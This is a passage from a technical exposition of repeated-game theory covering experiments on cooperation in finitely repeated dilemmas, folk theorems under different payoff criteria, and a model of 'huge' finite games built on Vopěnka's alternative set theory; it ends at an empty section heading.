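In the easy game, a player could gain 12 points, worth between 3.6 and 5.4 cents, by defecting against a cooperator at the last stage. That is about 3% of the 408 points that eight stages of mutual cooperation yield, yet in later games only 3% of players cooperated at the last stage. In this experiment, people did not ignore a visible gain merely because it was small compared with the payoff of the whole game.

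As players gained experience, defection spread to earlier stages. Most players came to use threshold strategies, cooperating until a planned stage as long as the other player did, and then defecting. In the easy game with eight stages, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Among pairs that cooperated at the first stage, the most common stage for the first defection moved about one stage earlier for every ten games played.

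This also explains why earlier studies disagree. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and some defect early by mistake or as an experiment. As they learn to use threshold strategies, early defections become rarer and cooperation at the first stage rises. But players also move their thresholds earlier, so average cooperation can go up or down depending on the payoffs, the length of the game and the number of repetitions.

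The unravelling was very slow when the payoffs favoured cooperation. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated much longer sessions. In the easy eight-stage game, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated at the first stage after extensive experience, and some cooperation remained after 1,000 games. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. The best strategy in the easy eight-stage game at the end of the experiment was to start defecting at stage 5 or 6. Many players waited longer, but they lost little by doing so.

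Embrey and colleagues see some support for approximate equilibrium in how initial cooperation depends on the payoffs, and they cannot rule out that cooperation would eventually settle at a positive level. But the steady movement of the thresholds suggests that people do respond to small gains, though slowly. A model with a fixed tolerance for small losses would describe the first few dozen games better than the long run.

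Players may also defect at different times because they have different beliefs about their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants in finitely and indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas what they thought the other player would do. Participants' beliefs were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game. But their beliefs about the other player's strategy varied substantially. Someone who expects a partner to cooperate for longer has a good reason to defect later, even if they tolerate no loss.

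Behaviour in centipede game experiments also departs from backward induction. In a systematic review, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) found that people cooperate frequently except under certain extreme conditions, and that payoffs influence cooperation more than most other factors. In the four-move version described earlier, passing to the end is an ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of 1, just as cooperation is in game A under the simple sum. But the evidence from the two games is not interchangeable, because a centipede player can only pass until some move and then stop. As Embrey and colleagues observe, the rules therefore impose the threshold strategies that players of a repeated dilemma first have to learn.

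Laboratory markets can become collusive for reasons other than tolerance of small losses. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Friedman, Huck and colleagues had participants repeat a Cournot game without telling them how profits depended on output. After each period, participants saw only what each firm had produced and earned. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods. After about 100 periods it began to fall, dropped below the stage equilibrium, and ended far into the collusive range. The fitted models suggest that participants at first imitated the most profitable firm and later switched to other rules. Participants could not have knowingly accepted a small loss, because they could not calculate their best reply.

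## Overtaking and the limit of means: from endless games back to long finite ones

Players who cooperate until the end of a finite game pass up a small gain at the last stage. An endless game has no last stage, so they can cooperate in an exact equilibrium. Which equilibria exist depends on how the players value a temporary loss. Under the limit of means it has no effect, under overtaking it counts in full, and under discounting it counts for less the later it comes.

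### Punishments that cost nothing

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use a stage game in which punishing is expensive:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better with C than with D whatever the other does, so (C, C) is the only stage equilibrium. A player who faces D can still get 0, the minmax payoff, by choosing C. But the punisher loses 2 per stage by holding a player to 0.

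Suppose the players repeat a cycle of three stages of (C, C) and one of (D, D), which gives each an average payoff of 0.5. Both would do better by always choosing C, but the cycle still gives each player more than the minmax payoff, so a folk theorem has to cover it. A player who chooses C at a (D, D) stage gets 0 instead of −1. The other player can respond by choosing D for a while before both return to the cycle.

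Under the limit of means, the punisher needs no reward for this response, because a punishment of any finite length leaves the long-run average at 0.5. A single deviation doesn't change the average either. Only a player who keeps deviating could raise it, and punishing each deviation for long enough prevents that. Sorin (1992) describes a general rule in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*. After a deviation at stage n, the others punish until the deviator's average is within 1/n of its level on the path. In the example this takes at most n stages, because n payoffs of 0 bring even an average of 1 down to 0.5.

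The players have to set the length of the punishment when the deviation occurs. If it lasted until the deviator's average had fallen, the punisher could choose C throughout. The average would never fall, and both would get 1 forever, more than the 0.5 they get on the path.

Aumann and Shapley, in *Long-term competition* (written in 1976, reprinted in 2009), and Rubinstein independently proved the general result that, under the limit of means, players can support every feasible combination of payoffs at or above the minmax levels in a subgame perfect equilibrium. These are the only Nash equilibrium payoffs, so subgame perfection excludes none of them.

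### When every unit counts

The words "at or above" matter when a player's average payoff equals the minmax payoff. Suppose the players of endless game A repeat the cycle (C, C), (C, D), (C, D), and defect forever after any deviation. Player 1 gets 3, 0, 0 in each cycle, an average of 1, which is the minmax payoff. Player 1 could instead defect at the first stage and get 4, then 1 at every later stage.

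| Player 1's running total after stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the cycle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Defecting at stage 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Following the cycle and defecting both give player 1 a long-run average payoff of 1, so player 1 is willing to follow the cycle under the limit of means. Under overtaking, the cycle is not an equilibrium because the defector's total payoff stays at least one unit ahead forever.

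In his 1979 paper, Rubinstein describes exactly which outcomes players can repeat at every stage in a Nash equilibrium under overtaking, and calls them strongly forced outcomes. In such an outcome, each player either cannot gain by changing only their own action or gets strictly more than their minmax payoff, which lets the others punish a deviation. Under the limit of means, it is enough that every player gets at least their minmax payoff.

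Subgame perfection can exclude some strongly forced outcomes, because a punisher now loses something too. In Rubinstein's example, the minmax payoff is 0 for the row player and 1 for the column player. The game below has the same minmax payoffs and works the same way. The players do not randomise.

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A₂** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

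The players can repeat (A₁, B₁) forever in a Nash equilibrium. The row player could get 2 by switching to A₂, but the column player threatens to respond with B₃ forever, which would leave the row player with 0. The column player has no reason to deviate from B₁.

Under overtaking, the column player's threat to choose B₃ is not credible. The column player can get 1 at every stage by choosing B₁ against A₁ and B₂ against A₂, and can never get more than 1. It therefore loses one unit each time it chooses B₃ and cannot make up the loss later. The column player will never choose B₃, so the row player can choose A₂ forever and get 2 per stage. Under the limit of means, the column player can choose B₃ for any finite number of stages without lowering its long-run average, and (A₁, B₁) forever is a subgame perfect outcome.

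The overtaking criterion also requires a decision about how to treat random payoffs. In another of Rubinstein's games, the row player can take a sure payoff of 1 or play a matching game that pays 2 or 0 with equal chances. In the stage equilibrium, the row player plays the matching game. In the repeated game, the row player can keep playing it until their total is one unit above the number of stages played, then take the sure payoff forever. With probability 1 they eventually reach that point, and their total then stays one unit above the number of stages. If players compare actual payoffs, repeating the stage equilibrium forever is therefore not an equilibrium.

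If players compare expected payoffs, as in Rubinstein's main definition, the plan brings no gain, since the expected total after T stages is T with or without it. After 100 stages, the row player is one unit ahead with a probability of about 92%. In the remaining cases, the row player is about 11.6 units behind on average, which exactly offsets the likely gain.

### Longer punishments for those who refuse to punish

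Rubinstein proves that players can repeat any outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under overtaking if it gives every player strictly more than their minmax payoff. A player who leaves the path faces a punishment long enough to wipe out the gain. A player who refuses to carry out that punishment faces a longer one, because refusing spares them the payoff they would lose in all the remaining punishment stages. Someone who refuses to punish the refuser faces a longer one still, and so on.

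In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, the lengths grow quickly. Count every stage on the path at its average of 0.5. A player who deviates gains 1 and then loses 0.5 at each punishing stage, so two stages are enough. Suppose a player who should punish for t stages refuses. This player gets 1 immediately and then 0 for s stages, instead of −2 for t stages followed by the path. Without discounting, refusing brings no gain if

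−2t + 0.5(s + 1 − t) ≥ 1

which means that s must be at least 5t + 1. The next table also gives the lengths for players with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Punishment for | Overtaking | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the path | 2 stages | 3 stages |
| Refusing to carry out that punishment | 11 stages | 18 stages |
| Refusing to punish the refuser | 56 stages | 187 stages |
| Refusing at the next level | 281 stages | No length is enough |

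Under overtaking, the players can always make the next punishment longer, and a longer one is always harsher. With discounting at δ = 0.99, punishing for 187 stages gives the punisher an expected discounted total of about −162, while refusing and then getting 0 forever is worth 1. Fudenberg and Maskin show that punishment breaks down this way for every δ below 1. A higher δ allows a few more levels of punishment, but eventually a player will refuse to punish, and then the threats at all the earlier levels fail too.

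With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem by having both punish each other at the same time. In the example, both choose D for one stage after any deviation and then start the cycle again. If anyone deviates during this stage, they repeat it. Choosing C when the plan requires D therefore gains 1 now but delays the three good stages of the cycle. The plan is subgame perfect if

δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1

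or δ ≥ 0.544. One stage of mutual punishment is enough at this discount factor, whereas the scheme of ever longer punishments fails even at δ = 0.99. Punishing no longer benefits one player at the other's expense, since both want to get the bad stage over with. In general, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players can support any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax levels.

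Game A needs no such arrangement. Mutual defection is a stage equilibrium and already holds both players to the minmax payoff, so neither player has to make a sacrifice to punish the other. Under overtaking, a single stage of mutual defection deters defection because a defector gains 1 and then loses 2. Under discounting, the same punishment requires δ ≥ 0.5, two stages require δ ≥ 0.366, and permanent defection requires δ ≥ 1/3, below which the players cannot cooperate at all without randomising.

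### Rewards for punishers

Three players may be unable to punish one another simultaneously. In an example by Fudenberg and Maskin, each of three players chooses one of two actions. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but then they also get 0.

At any stage, one player can get an expected payoff of at least 1/4, however the others randomise. Two of the three players must each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2, so if the remaining player chooses it too, all three match with probability at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The remaining player can get at least 1/4 now and at least w later, so w must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw, and hence at least 1/4 for every δ below 1. Without discounting, Rubinstein's theorem allows all three to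 average 0.01.

So the equilibrium payoffs can change suddenly at δ = 1. Fudenberg and Maskin consider such games degenerate because all three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can be rewarded without rewarding the others. If payoffs can vary independently, patient players can hold a deviator to the minmax payoff for a limited time, then move to a path that gives the punishers slightly more than they would otherwise get. Benoît and Krishna use the same kind of reward in long finite games.

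Suppose a punisher loses 2 at each of ten stages and then gets 0.1 more at every later stage than it would have after refusing to punish. With δ = 0.99, the losses total about 19, but the reward is worth only 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰/0.01 ≈ 9. With δ = 0.999, the losses total just under 20 and the reward is worth about 99. A small permanent reward therefore outweighs the losses when the players are patient enough, and no further levels of punishment are needed.

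Fudenberg and Maskin also show that players can punish by randomising even if the others see only the resulting actions. The punisher's later reward depends on the action taken, so the punisher is equally willing to choose any action in the mix. Cavounidis and colleagues' work on Blackwell equilibria shows that such rewards have to fit one particular discount factor. In *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, Fudenberg and Maskin find that the Nash and subgame perfect payoffs can coincide at discount factors below 1, before either set has reached its limit.

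Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* extends the comparison to groups of players. In a strong equilibrium, no group can gain by deviating together. Requiring this after every history does not change the set of payoffs under the limit of means, but it can under overtaking.

### Criteria under which the distant future fades

When comparing an endless game with a long finite one, it helps to know how much the stages after some late date can affect payoffs. A game is continuous at infinity if what happens after stage T can change a player's payoff only by an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows. *On Games of Perfect Information* (Carmona 2003) defines this as the condition that for every ε > 0 there is a T such that any two endless histories that agree through stage T differ in payoff by less than ε.

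Stage payoffs in endless game A range from 0 to 4, so play after stage T can change a discounted sum by at most 4δᵀ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, this bound is less than 0.01 for T ≥ 79.

| Criterion in endless game A | Largest effect of play after stage T | Continuous at infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 4δᵀ/(1 − δ), which shrinks to 0 | Yes |
| Discount factors that fall towards 1/2 | Shrinks to 0 | Yes |
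| Limit of means | 4, however large T is | No |
| Worst stage payoff | 4, however large T is | No |

The definition does not apply directly to overtaking, because overtaking assigns no numbers to histories. But overtaking effectively lacks the property, since a unit of payoff at stage 1,000,000 counts as much as one at stage 1.

Mailath and colleagues note that discounting is sufficient if stage payoffs stay within fixed limits, but may not be if payoffs can grow. In one of their examples, a single player chooses each period whether to wait or stop, and stopping at period t is worth 1 − δ²ᵗ when discounted to the start. Stopping later is always better, but a player who never stops gets nothing, so the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium even though the player discounts. Plans to stop very late are almost optimal, but as the stopping date moves back they converge to the worst plan, which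 is never to stop.

Continuity at infinity also explains when one can test a profile one departure at a time in an endless game. *An Infinite Extensive Form* (Ray, 2006) describes a person who chooses a or b at every stage and gets 1 if they choose a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gives 0, and changing any finite number of choices brings no gain, although changing infinitely many to a would give 1. In a game that is continuous at infinity, a profitable plan of infinitely many changes would still be profitable without the changes beyond some late stage, so at least one of the remaining changes would bring a gain by itself.

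### Cutting an endless game short

Fudenberg and Levine's *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (1983, reprinted 2008) connects endless games that are continuous at infinity to the finite games made by cutting them off after T stages. A profile is subgame perfect in the endless game if and only if it is the limit of approximate equilibria of these finite games as T grows without limit and the tolerance ε shrinks to zero. Convergence here means that, after each given history, the actions the profiles prescribe approach those the limit prescribes.

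One half of the result starts from an equilibrium of the endless game, where no player can gain by deviating. Cutting the game off after T stages changes each player's payoff only by the value of the missing stages, so in game A any gain from deviating in the finite game is at most 4δᵀ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the grim trigger is an equilibrium of the endless game. In a game of 50 stages, a player can gain about 0.006 by defecting at the end, discounted to the start. With 100 stages, the gain is about 0.00003.

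For the converse, suppose that a sequence of approximate equilibria converges to a profile from which some player could gain γ by deviating after some history. Far enough along the sequence, the profiles agree closely with the limit for many stages, and later stages hardly matter, so the same deviation would gain almost γ. But by then the tolerance has fallen below that gain, so these profiles could not have been approximate equilibria.

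This argument would fail under the limit of means. In endless game A, cooperating after every history is not an equilibrium under that criterion, but it is the limit of plans in which the players ignore all defections until stage n and follow the grim trigger afterwards. Each plan is an equilibrium because a defector can gain only at finitely many stages. As n grows, the punishment starts later, and it disappears in the limit.

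The theorem also helps show that an equilibrium exists. He and Sun (2020) describe it as the result that settled existence for endless games with finitely many actions. Each finite game has an equilibrium, and when there are finitely many actions, some sequence of these equilibria always converges. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) takes the same approach to a game in which players have private information. It first proves that an approximate equilibrium of the m-period game is also an approximate equilibrium of the endless game, with a tolerance larger by a term that vanishes as m grows.

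Carmona keeps the game infinite but simplifies its payoffs. In games where one player moves at a time, he rounds payoffs to multiples of a small unit and makes them depend only on the first k periods. Backward induction then solves each simplified game, even if players choose from a continuum of actions, because only finitely many payoffs remain. The solutions are approximate equilibria of the original game.

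In Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, players measure losses from the start of the game. Mailath and colleagues show that the theorem would be false if players instead measured each loss when it occurred, because no approximate equilibria of finite game A would then converge to the grim trigger.

### The jump in game A

If the game is continuous at infinity, any limit of exact equilibria of the finite games is an equilibrium of the endless game. But not every equilibrium of the endless game has to be such a limit. In game A, the finite equilibria converge only to permanent defection, so when δ is at least 1/3, the grim trigger joins the set of exact equilibria only when T becomes infinite. The set of approximate equilibria does not jump in this way, because it already includes the grim trigger when the finite game is long enough.

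In game B with δ = 0.5, the players can cooperate until the last two stages, play (E, E) in those, and threaten permanent defection if anyone deviates. As T grows, the last two stages come later, and these exact equilibria converge to the grim trigger.

Not every game with a unique finite equilibrium has a jump either. In Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and the game ends when one accepts. If one round remains, the proposer keeps everything. With two rounds, the responder can wait a round and get everything, which is worth δ now, so the first proposer keeps 1 − δ. The next table gives the first proposer's share for δ = 0.9.

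| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 50 | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's share | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.526 |

The finite equilibria converge to 1/(1 + δ), which is the only subgame perfect division in the endless game. Each step backwards multiplies the effect of a change in the last round by δ. If the last proposer kept 0.99 instead of 1, the first share in a 50-round game would change by only 0.00006. In game A, by contrast, a change at the last stage need not fade. If the players can cooperate there, they can cooperate at every earlier stage.

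Fudenberg and Maskin obtain cooperation in long finite games without tolerance by introducing a small doubt. Suppose that in finite game A, with the simple sum, each player follows the grim trigger mechanically with probability 1% and otherwise maximises their payoff. With ν stages left, a player who cooperates gets 3ν if the other is of the mechanical type, and at worst 0 now and 1 at each later stage if not. A player who defects gets at most 4 now and 1 at each later stage. Cooperating is therefore better if

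0.01 × 3ν + 0.99(ν − 1) > ν + 3

which holds from ν = 200 on. In a game of 1,000 stages, even players who maximise their payoff cooperate for at least the first 801 stages, and in a game of a million they do so at all but at most the last 199.

Other mechanical types lead to other equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in long finite games with two players, a suitable choice of type can yield approximately any payoffs above the minmax levels, however unlikely that type is. These are the same payoffs as in the endless game. A model with such types therefore gives narrower predictions than the folk theorem only if there is a reason to expect one type rather than another.

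Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, also shows that subgame perfection rules out almost no behaviour over a finite part of an endless game. For example, player 1 in endless game A may cooperate for 100 stages while player 2 defects, if both cooperate afterwards and respond to any deviation with permanent defection. Player 1 accepts this if 3δ¹⁰⁰ is at least 1, which requires δ ≥ 0.989. An observer who watched only those 100 stages would see player 1 exploited at every stage. In a game of exactly 100 stages, both would always defect. Sakahara and Sato apply criteria for endless games to finite games that are too long to count.

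### One profile for all long games

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem allows a different approximate equilibrium for each length of game. Sorin's survey describes a stronger property, uniform equilibrium. A strategy profile is a uniform equilibrium if the players' average payoffs over the first n stages converge as n grows and, for every ε > 0, there is a number N such that no player can gain more than ε on average by deviating in any game of N or more stages. The players can therefore use the same strategies without knowing how long the game will last.

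The grim trigger in game A is a uniform equilibrium, since defecting at the end raises the average payoff by only 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Sorin shows that the usual construction behind the folk theorem also gives a uniform equilibrium, because the total gain from a deviation stays below a fixed number.

A uniform equilibrium is also nearly optimal for patient players. The discounted average of an endless sequence of payoffs is a weighted mean of its averages over the first 1, 2, 3, … stages. As δ approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on averages over many stages, where no deviation can gain more than ε.

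Not every equilibrium under the limit of means is uniform. Suppose the players of endless game A plan to cooperate, but respond to a defection at stage 1 in an odd way. The other player continues to cooperate through stage 10, defects until stage 100, cooperates until stage 1,000, defects until stage 10,000, and so on. A player who always defects then has these averages:

| After stage | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
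|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector's average | 4 | 1.3 | 3.73 | 1.27 | 3.73 |

Cooperation gives an average of 3, and the defector's average never stays above it, so defecting does not improve the payoff under the limit of means. But if the game ended after stage 1,000 or stage 100,000, the defector would have gained 0.73 per stage. This profile is not a uniform equilibrium, because the gain does not vanish in long games.

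A profile can be uniform even if no exact discounted equilibrium has similar payoffs. In an example Sorin discusses, players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions and player 3 takes no action. Player 1 gets 1 if the actions match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Player 3 gets 1 only if both choose the second action. For every δ below 1, the only equilibrium is for players 1 and 2 to randomise evenly at every stage, which gives player 3 an average of 1/4.

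Players 1 and 2 could instead take turns winning, always matching on the second action when it is player 1's turn. Each of the three players would then average 1/2. Player 2 could gain by switching actions on player 1's turn, after which player 1 would randomise forever. The switch raises player 2's total by at most 1 in a game of any length, so the plan is a uniform equilibrium. With δ = 0.9, it raises player 2's discounted average from 0.474 to 0.55, and with δ = 0.99 from 0.497 to 0.505. The gain shrinks as players become more patient but stays positive, so the plan is not an exact equilibrium at any δ below 1.

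A Blackwell equilibrium must be an exact equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, while a uniform equilibrium may leave players small gains from deviating but must also work in long finite games. In game A, the grim trigger meets both requirements. Sorin prefers the endless game for results that should not depend on the exact length. His reasons are that players in a real finite game often do not know when it will end, and that the discounted game requires them to know the discount factor precisely.

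## Finite games too long to count: the model of Sakahara and Sato

Sakahara and Sato study finite games with so many stages that one more or less makes no noticeable difference. In this respect they are like endless games, in which a single stage has no effect on the average payoff, but they still have a last stage at which the players may want to defect. Sakahara and Sato trace the finite horizon paradox to the ordinary number system, in which a billion dollar bills and a billion and one are different amounts, although nobody could tell the two heaps apart. The players in their model treat such amounts as equal.

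### Numbers beyond the horizon

The model uses the alternative set theory that the Czech mathematician Petr Vopěnka published in 1979. Trlifajová (2023), in *Infinity and Continuum in the Alternative Set Theory*, writes that Vopěnka wanted mathematics to describe vagueness, which he thought science had overlooked. One of his examples is the hairs you can pull from a hairy man before he becomes bald. They are part of a definite set, all the hairs on his head, but the part has no exact boundary. Vopěnka calls a vague part of a set a semiset and pictures its edge as a horizon. *Alternative Mathematics without Actual Infinity* (2012) quotes his remark that the horizon is a boundary of our view and not of the world.

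In this theory, a whole number n is finite if every part of the collection 1, 2, …, n is exactly defined, and huge if some part is vague. An axiom ensures that huge numbers exist, and the usual arithmetic applies to them. If τ is huge, then τ + 1 is larger than τ, and a game of τ stages has a last stage and a second-to-last one. A finite number plus one is still finite, so there is no largest finite number and no smallest huge one.

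This affects proofs by induction. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. If the property is exactly defined, all numbers have it, including the huge ones, but if it is vague, Trlifajová explains, the conclusion holds only for finite numbers. Being finite is a vague property, since 0 is finite and n + 1 is finite whenever n is, but τ is not. Vopěnka thereby avoids the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is still a heap.

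No number that anyone can write down is huge. Haniková (2026), in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, points out that raising one finite number to the power of another always gives a finite number. The theory therefore has a short proof that even 67 raised to the power 257⁷²⁹ is finite. A billion dollar bills and a million stages of game A are finite too. Vopěnka also mentioned a version in which concrete collections have vague parts, but he admitted that it is inconsistent in the classical sense, and Haniková knows of no study of it. The results about huge games therefore describe an idealisation, and anyone who applies them to a million stages has to argue that players see a million as if it were huge.

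### What the players cannot tell apart

Players in the model regard two ordinary-sized amounts as equal if they differ by less than 1/n for every finite n, so 3 and 3 + 1/τ are equal to them. They also regard all amounts that exceed every finite number as equal, and Sakahara and Sato write each of these as ∞. The totals τ, τ + 1 and 2τ therefore all count as ∞. Similarly, −τ and −2τ both count as −∞.

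Players may also be unable to tell some stages apart. In the perspective view, a player looks along the game from the inside and can distinguish the stages at a finite distance from the start or the end, but all the stages in the middle merge into one. In the bird's-eye view, the player sees the whole history from above and cannot distinguish two stages if the distance between them is a negligible fraction of τ.

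| Pair of stages | Perspective view | Bird's-eye view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Distinct | Merged |
| τ/4 and τ/2 | Merged | Distinct |
| τ/2 and τ/2 + 1 | Merged | Merged |
| τ − 1 and τ | Distinct | Merged |

The view determines how much each stage counts. In the perspective view, each stage near the start or the end counts once, and the middle has infinite weight. In the bird's-eye view, a single stage has no weight, but the stretch from τ/4 to τ/2 has a weight of one quarter. Sakahara and Sato use the perspective view for the simple sum, the discounted sum and overtaking, and the bird's-eye view for the limit of means. They allow only histories in which each player takes the same action at merged stages, so the middle works like a single decision.

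### When repeating the stage solution is an equilibrium

In an ordinary finite game with an additive criterion, repeating a subgame perfect equilibrium of the stage game at every stage is subgame perfect. Sakahara and Sato prove the same for huge games under three conditions.

The first condition is weak separability. If a player likes one outcome at least as much as another in a single stage, replacing the second with the first at one stage must not make the whole history worse. Strict separability also requires the history to improve when the player strictly prefers the new outcome. If a player gets 3 at each of τ stages and these payoffs are raised to 4 one at a time, strict separability requires the player to distinguish τ + 1 histories, each better than the last. Sakahara and Sato assume that people who face infinitely many alternatives regard some of them as the same, and prove that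 such people cannot satisfy strict separability.

Huge transitivity extends ordinary transitivity to chains with a huge number of links. It can fail, as in the fractions 0/τ, 1/τ, 2/τ, …, τ/τ, where nobody can tell any fraction from the next but the first is 0 and the last is 1. With both conditions, undoing the departures from the stage solution one by one never makes a plan worse, just as in an ordinary finite game.

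Sakahara and Sato call their third condition dynamic consistency, but it does not concern whether players keep to their plans. It requires players to be indifferent between a game that ends after a given stage and the same game with one more stage in which everyone follows the stage solution. In the prisoner's dilemma and the chain store game, every stage leads to the next, and the proof does not use this condition. It matters in the centipede game, for which Sakahara and Sato use these payoffs in each stage:

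| What happens in a stage | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stops | −1 | 3 |
| Both pass, and the next stage begins | 2 | 2 |

In a single stage, player 2 would stop to get 3 instead of 2, so player 1 stops first to avoid −1. Adding a stage in which player 1 stops at once adds 0 to both totals, so the players are indifferent to the extra stage and the condition holds. Often a weaker condition is enough. The extra stage must not be better than no extra stage if the stage solution ends the game, as it does here, and must not be worse if the stage solution keeps the game going.

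### Infinite totals under the simple sum

The stage solution may no longer be the only equilibrium. Suppose the players have passed at every stage of the centipede game and reach stage τ.

| What happens at stage τ | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 2τ − 2 | 2τ − 2 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stops | 2τ − 3 | 2τ + 1 |
| Both pass | 2τ | 2τ |

In ordinary arithmetic, player 2 gains 1 by stopping, but in the model all six totals are ∞, so both players are willing to pass. A player who stops after finitely many stages is worse off, with only a finite total. Passing to the end is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium.

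Sakahara and Sato use a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of game A. In their equilibrium, the players cooperate unless only finitely many stages remain and they have both cooperated only finitely many times before. If both follow this rule, they cooperate in every stage. Sakahara and Sato also prove a general version for any stage outcome that keeps the game going and gives every player a positive payoff.

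Sakahara and Sato interpret this as satiation, meaning that at some point the players have won so much that they lose interest in more. They think this matches how people naturally understand the centipede game, and cite the review by Krockow, Colman and Pulford, which found frequent cooperation in experiments. The review is weak support for this explanation, because laboratory games have a finite number of moves and pay finite sums.

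The simple sum also permits cooperation without giving the players any reason to prefer it. In game A, permanent cooperation is worth 3τ to each player and permanent defection is worth τ, but both totals are ∞. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium because the stage solution satisfies the conditions above. Play in the early stages is arbitrary. For example, player 1 could cooperate for the first thousand stages while player 2 defects, and both could then defect until the end regardless of earlier play. Player 1's total is ∞ in any case, so player 1 gains nothing by defecting earlier.

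In the blurred middle of the game, a player makes one choice for a huge number of stages. If the other player cooperates, cooperating and defecting both yield a payoff of ∞. If the other defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields ∞. Defecting is therefore never worse than cooperating and sometimes better. A player cooperates only if they expect the other to cooperate, and even then they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

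### Moving the zero point

The result also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Sakahara and Sato subtract 4 from every payoff in game A, so that mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and a lone defector gets 0. This lowers an ordinary sum over T stages by 4T for every history, so the ranking of histories stays the same. In the huge game, however, mutual cooperation is now worth −τ, or −∞, while a player who always defects against a cooperator gets 0. Their cooperative profile is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

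The next table extends their example to other amounts. It gives the value of the blurred middle to a player.

| Subtracted from every payoff | Both cooperate | Player defects alone | Player cooperates alone | Both defect | Is mutual cooperation an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | Yes |
| 2 | ∞ | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ | No |
| 4 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | No |
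| 5 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | Yes |

If one subtracts 2, mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, as in the original dilemma. If one subtracts 5, cooperation is an equilibrium again, but only because every history is worth −∞ and the players are therefore indifferent. The rows differ only in the zero point, so applying the model requires a reason for choosing a particular zero point. A natural choice is the player's position without the game, but then the sign of the payoffs is an important fact about the application and no longer a convention.

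The failure in the row for 4 also depends on treating the middle as a single decision. Suppose instead that the players could respond to each other within the middle and followed the grim trigger. A defector would get 0 once and at most −3 at every later stage. A player who defected only near the end would already have received −1 a huge number of times. All these totals are −∞, so the grim trigger would be an equilibrium, again because no player could improve the total.

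### Discounting and the near future

If δ is an ordinary number below 1, stages in the distant future have so little weight that even τ of them together change the discounted total by an amount indistinguishable from 0. Sakahara and Sato show that the players can then follow the stage solution at all stages a finite distance from the start and do anything afterwards, because a deviation at those later stages does not distinguishably change a player's total.

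They also conclude that passing to the end of the centipede game is no longer an equilibrium, because deviating becomes profitable. With their payoffs, this is true only if players are impatient. The table gives player 2's discounted total if player 1 always passes.

| Player 2's plan | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at stage 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop at stage 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
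| Always pass | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |

Stopping at any finite stage gives player 2 one unit more at that stage but two fewer at every later one. When δ is at least 1/3, the later losses are at least as large as the gain. Player 1 always loses by stopping if player 2 keeps passing. Neither player cares about huge stages, so passing to the end is subgame perfect in the discounted game too. For the same reason, the grim trigger is an equilibrium of huge game A when δ is at least 1/3, as it is in the endless game. There is no last finite stage, so backward induction cannot start at one. The proposition about following the stage solution early is still correct, but it describes only some of the equilibria.

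Distant play is unconstrained only if the players value it from stage 1. A player who reaches stage τ/2 and discounts from there counts the gain of 1 from defecting in full. In ordinary arithmetic, both ways of valuing payoffs rank plans in the same order. In this model, discounting back to stage 1 shrinks the gain so much that the players round it to 0. A constant δ therefore no longer guarantees dynamic consistency in the usual sense, and a player may defect at stage τ/2 even though the plan to cooperate there looked just as good at the start.

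This goes beyond continuity at infinity, which, according to *Infinite horizon extensive form games coalgebraically* (2022), concerns only how distant actions affect the *current* payoff. Continuity at infinity does not imply that players will be careless once they reach the distant stages. Mailath and colleagues' objection to measuring losses from the start of the game therefore applies to this model too.

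### An investment and a diet

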